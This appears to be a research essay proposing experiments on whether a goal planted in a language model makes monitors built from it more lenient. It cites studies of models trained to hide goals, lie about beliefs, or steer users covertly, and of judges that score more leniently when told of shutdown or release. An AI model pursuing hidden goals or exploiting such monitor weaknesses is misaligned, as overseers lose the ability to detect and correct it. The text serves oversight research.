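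The matched copy needs its own fine-tuning because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites an earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. The paper therefore compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models fine-tuned on secure code, rather than with the untouched originals.

The commands should also include harmless clean-ups. If the goal copy's monitor approves more clean-ups of every kind, the goal has made it more lenient towards clean-ups in general, and a stricter threshold might compensate. If it approves more of the harmful ones only, it has become worse at distinguishing harmful clean-ups from harmless ones, and changing the threshold will not restore that ability.

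### Models with planted goals

Researchers have already made many of the models this experiment needs. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and studied how auditors might discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built on that work and released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour.

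Each model showed the behaviour it was trained to show more strongly than the original Llama 3.3 70B did. But Sheshadri and colleagues studied whether an AI investigator could identify the behaviour by examining the model, and they did not build monitors from the models. Their main comparison was with the original, so an experimenter would still have to make the matched copies.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such models should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep their general abilities, and produce natural-looking text and activations. According to the paper, Marks and colleagues explicitly reported only how often the behaviour appeared. It could therefore be hard to rule out general damage in a monitor built from a model like theirs.

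Training a model to behave in a certain way does not necessarily give it a corresponding goal. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. The models might only have learned to give certain answers. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 new models and checked that the hidden beliefs affected other tasks. For example, one model denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine word endings when it translated the user's sentences into French.

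Their questions were also of two kinds, much like the commands in the basic experiment. For the models with a hidden belief about gender, 78 questions were about gender and 80 were about things the models had nothing to hide about, such as the user's age or hair colour.

*Telling FIBS* comes closest to showing a planted goal changing a monitor's score. Two models denied, in the same words, having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it and was lying. A probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. If the text counts as the probe's input, the probe was not insulated from the goal, since its score changed while the text stayed the same. But the change exposed the goal instead of helping the model pursue it. An experimenter therefore has to record both whether a verdict changes and in which direction.

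None of these studies runs the full experiment, with monitors built from both copies and judging both kinds of command. That remains a proposal.

### Controls from the study of perception

Even a shift that appears only on clean-ups could have several explanations. Firestone and Scholl identified six pitfalls in experiments on people, and each suggests a control.

The El Greco fallacy suggests a test in which a uniform shift in apparent risk should cancel out. Suppose the goal makes every clean-up look less risky to the monitor, so that a deletion with a risk of 60 out of 100 looks like a 50. If asked for a numerical score, the monitor will report 50. Suppose it is instead shown other clean-ups that people have already rated and asked which one is as risky as the deletion. It should choose the one rated 60, because that one also looks like a 50, and the shift should disappear. If the monitor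 still chooses a clean-up rated 50, the goal is not lowering the apparent risk of all clean-ups equally, and may instead affect only how the monitor treats the command awaiting approval.

This proposed test works only if the distortion affects the reference cases as much as the command. An experimenter could check this by having both monitors rate the reference cases against unrelated harms. If the distortion does cancel out, a remedy could be to have the monitor rank each command against known cases of the same kind.

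To distinguish perception from judgement, an experimenter can compare each monitor's internal representations with its verdict. The experimenter trains a probe on each monitor's activations to read a plain fact, such as whether a branch belongs to someone else. If the probes read that fact equally well in both monitors but the verdicts differ, the goal has probably affected what the monitor does with the information. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) made a similar comparison between models before and after alignment training. It examined activations as well as behaviour because a model might encode a bias without acting on it. None of the studies described here has made this comparison with a monitor built from a goal copy.

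People in the backpack experiment gave steeper estimates if they had guessed its purpose. A monitor that recognises a test might likewise judge more strictly than usual, which would hide its leniency. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write a special marker when it recognises an evaluation, without saying so in words. With such a marker, an experimenter could compare a monitor's verdicts on commands it took for tests with its verdicts on other commands. The marker is not ready for coding agents, because it appeared most often on benchmarks with structured answer formats and was rare on agents' tasks, even when the prompt stated that the model was under evaluation.

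Wording should be identical across the comparisons. Giving both monitors the same text is easy, but clean-ups and password thefts inevitably use different words, and one kind may be harder to judge. An experimenter can address this by giving one copy of the model the goal of finishing clean-ups and another the goal of steering users towards a particular cloud provider. Commands relevant to one copy's goal are irrelevant to the other's, so each set of commands serves as both test and control. Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of 14 behaviours planted in the same model would suit this design.

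A planted goal may change a monitor's verdict only by changing which passages it attends to, an effect that matters most when transcripts are long. To test this, the experimenter can give the two monitors being compared only the decisive passage. If their verdicts no longer differ, the difference came from which passages they attended to. Deleting one passage at a time would show which passages each monitor depends on. Both tests are proposals for monitors with planted goals.

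The last pitfall is that a monitor may be lenient towards clean-ups because it recognises the commands. Training a model to finish clean-ups also makes the commands familiar to it, and models tend to give higher scores to predictable text. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of the goal, an experimenter could train another copy on the same commands with the opposite goal of avoiding deletions. Familiarity should make the monitors from both copies more lenient towards clean-ups, whereas the goals should push them in opposite directions. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a related comparison, in which a monitor reads the reasoning of models with no hidden instruction, a benign one or a malign one. Those instructions were in the prompt, however, so the paper did not test goals that came from training.

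### Swapping the text, the weights and the training history

If the shift survives these controls, the experimenter can find its route by changing one thing at a time.

An experimenter can test the input route by keeping the monitor and the agent's action fixed and swapping the agent's commentary. For example, the monitor could judge the same harmful deletion with the goal copy's explanation, the matched copy's explanation, or none. Howe and Carroll have compared verdicts with and without a model's reasoning, but they did not swap in a matched model's reasoning.

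Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, ran a different text swap. Three judge models rated 1,520 saved responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the instructions included a sentence stating that low scores would lead to retraining or to permanent shutdown of the model that had supposedly written the responses, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. On one set of subtly harmful responses, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% as unsafe without such a sentence, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release.

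Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter, because it rewarded high scores instead of penalising low ones. They suggest that any mention of consequences may make judges avoid conflict. But a judge that favoured the model would also be lenient in all three cases, since high scores would spare the model retraining or shutdown and get it released. Telling the judge that high scores lead to shutdown would distinguish between the two explanations. So would adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to see whether any extra text has the same effect.

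The size of the effect is also uncertain. Averaged over the full results, the share of responses flagged as unsafe fell by about 2.7 percentage points on the HarmBench benchmark but by only 0.5 on the WildGuard benchmark. A search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning across 4,560 judgements found no consequence-related terms, so an experimenter can't rely on a monitor's reasoning to learn what influenced it.

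To test the shared-processing route, the experimenter keeps the text fixed and changes the weights. The cleanest version replaces the goal copy with the matched copy and keeps the instructions the same. With a probe, the experimenter can keep the readout and swap the network it reads from, provided the readout still works on the new network.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) swapped weights without planting a goal. They built reward models, which score other models' answers during training, from Llama and from Gemma with identical data and settings. They then had the reward models score single-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma versions did, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher.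 Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 labelled comparisons, and an additional test with Qwen still found a gap after that much training.

This is good evidence that a judge's starting weights can affect its scores long after the developer has trained it on independent labels. It doesn't show that a goal influenced the scores, because a bias towards certain words need not serve a goal.

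Swapping in an unrelated model also changes many verdicts for reasons that have nothing to do with a goal. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges differing only in their underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items, although judges were 96.5% accurate on average. Unless the test includes items irrelevant to the goal, an experimenter could easily mistake such disagreement for the goal's effect.

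A proposed test of the training route would train two monitors from the same starting weights on the same commands, one with labels from the goal copy and the other with labels from the matched copy. If the monitor trained on the goal copy's labels misses more harmful clean-ups, the goal copy influenced it through those labels. A proposed variation would train the monitors on unrelated text that each copy wrote, as in the research on subliminal learning.

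Several routes may operate together, so a full test needs every combination of the three swaps. Each swap has two settings, which makes eight combinations. Testing them all would show, for instance, whether the goal copy's excuses persuade only monitors that share its weights.

### How many commands a test needs

Suppose the matched copy's monitor misses 6% of harmful clean-ups, and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 12%. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of commands each monitor must judge is about

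n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two miss rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. This gives 7.85 × 0.162 / 0.0036, or about 350.

Adding irrelevant commands as a control raises n, because E depends on four miss rates and each varies by chance. If three of the rates are 6% and the fourth is 12%, the term in square brackets becomes 0.275 and n rises to about 600. Each monitor must then judge 600 harmful clean-ups and 600 other harmful commands, making 2,400 verdicts in total.

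These figures treat the two monitors' verdicts as unrelated. Since both monitors judge the same commands, the experimenter can use McNemar's test, which considers only the commands on which they differ. Suppose the goal copy's monitor alone misses 8% of the clean-ups, the matched copy's monitor alone misses 2%, and both miss another 4%. The miss rates are still 12% and 6%, but about 215 clean-ups are now enough to detect the difference. Gupta and colleagues also used McNemar's test, but acknowledge that their groups of 150 responses were sometimes too small to test separately.

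Two training runs may produce different models by chance, so one goal copy and one matched copy provide only a single comparison, however many commands their monitors judge. If the goal had no effect, all five pairs in a five-pair experiment would differ in the same direction about 6% of the time. With six pairs, this would happen about 3% of the time, so an experimenter using this simple test needs at least six pairs to meet the 5% significance level. The experimenter should also name the main comparison in advance, because 20 separate tests at that level would find one effect by chance on average, even if the goal had no effect.

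A language-model monitor may also give different verdicts on the same input. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts several times, with nothing changed between runs and the model's randomness setting at zero. The outcome still differed between runs on 21.2% of prompts. The average score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out.

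Yorke subtracts the disagreement between identical runs from the disagreement between setups. Suppose the goal copy's monitor and the matched copy's monitor give different verdicts on 9% of commands, while rerunning them changes 6% of the first monitor's verdicts and 8% of the second's. Identical runs then disagree 7% of the time on average, so the excess is 9 − 7 = 2 percentage points. A single comparison of the two monitors, without the reruns, would have put the difference at 9 points, more than four times as large.

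### What a null result rules out

Suppose the two monitors agree on all of 300 independent commands. If the true rate of changed verdicts were p, the chance of seeing no change would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%, so the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but only for commands of that kind. If just 20 of the 300 were force-pushes, the upper limit for force-pushes would be about 14%. The commands must also be independent. If the experimenter made the 300 by rewording 30 originals, they might provide little more information than the originals alone, and the upper limit for 30 commands is nearly 10%.

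A null result also means little unless the test can detect leniency when it exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes such a check. Before using a test to compare versions of OpenAI's o3, the researchers instructed a model to favour one party, such as the program that grades code, above all others and checked whether the test recovered that preference. An experimenter could similarly instruct a monitor to go easy on clean-ups and see whether the test detects the effect.

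The choice of detector can matter as much as the number of commands. Cooney and colleagues' detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie. On their trained models, the medians were only 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. *Telling FIBS* tested seven of those trained models and one new one, using probes trained on a much larger collection of falsehoods. The probes reached an AUROC of 90.4% to 99.7% on five of the eight. Balanced accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but someone using only the weaker detectors might have concluded that the activations held little evidence of the goal.

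A goal can also be inactive during a test. The new model in *Telling FIBS* steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider only if its prompt said that they were business customers. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to users of the free service. The paper suggests that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. A test that covered only those users would have missed the goal, so a null result applies only to the goals and circumstances tested.

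Planted goals may differ from goals that arise during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on narrow material leaves easily readable traces in its activations. A goal that developed gradually over many kinds of task might be harder to spot. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the model.

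Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar dependence. Their best tool helped the investigator identify more than 80% of the behaviours planted through documents, but it helped much less when the behaviours came from conversations. Experimenters should therefore plant each goal in more than one way. Even then, Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can confirm a hidden belief only if some method can detect it. This means the best-hidden goals may never appear among the test models.

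Another weakness of fixed sets of commands is that a monitor can do well on other models' actions and still be too lenient towards its own, as Khullar and colleagues found. But if each monitor judged only its own copy's actions, the two monitors would be judging different items. The experimenter can solve this by collecting transcripts from both copies and having both monitors judge all of them. If monitors are biased towards their own work, each will be lenient towards every kind of command its own copy wrote. Influence from the goal would instead make the goal copy's monitor lenient towards clean-ups, whichever copy wrote them.

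A developer can't run the basic experiment on a goal that arose unnoticed, because there is no matched copy of the model without the goal. An earlier checkpoint might lack the goal, but it would also lack other things the model learned later. Developers can use planted goals to compare ways of building monitors, but they still have to infer from the results whether a particular monitor would resist a goal nobody knows about.
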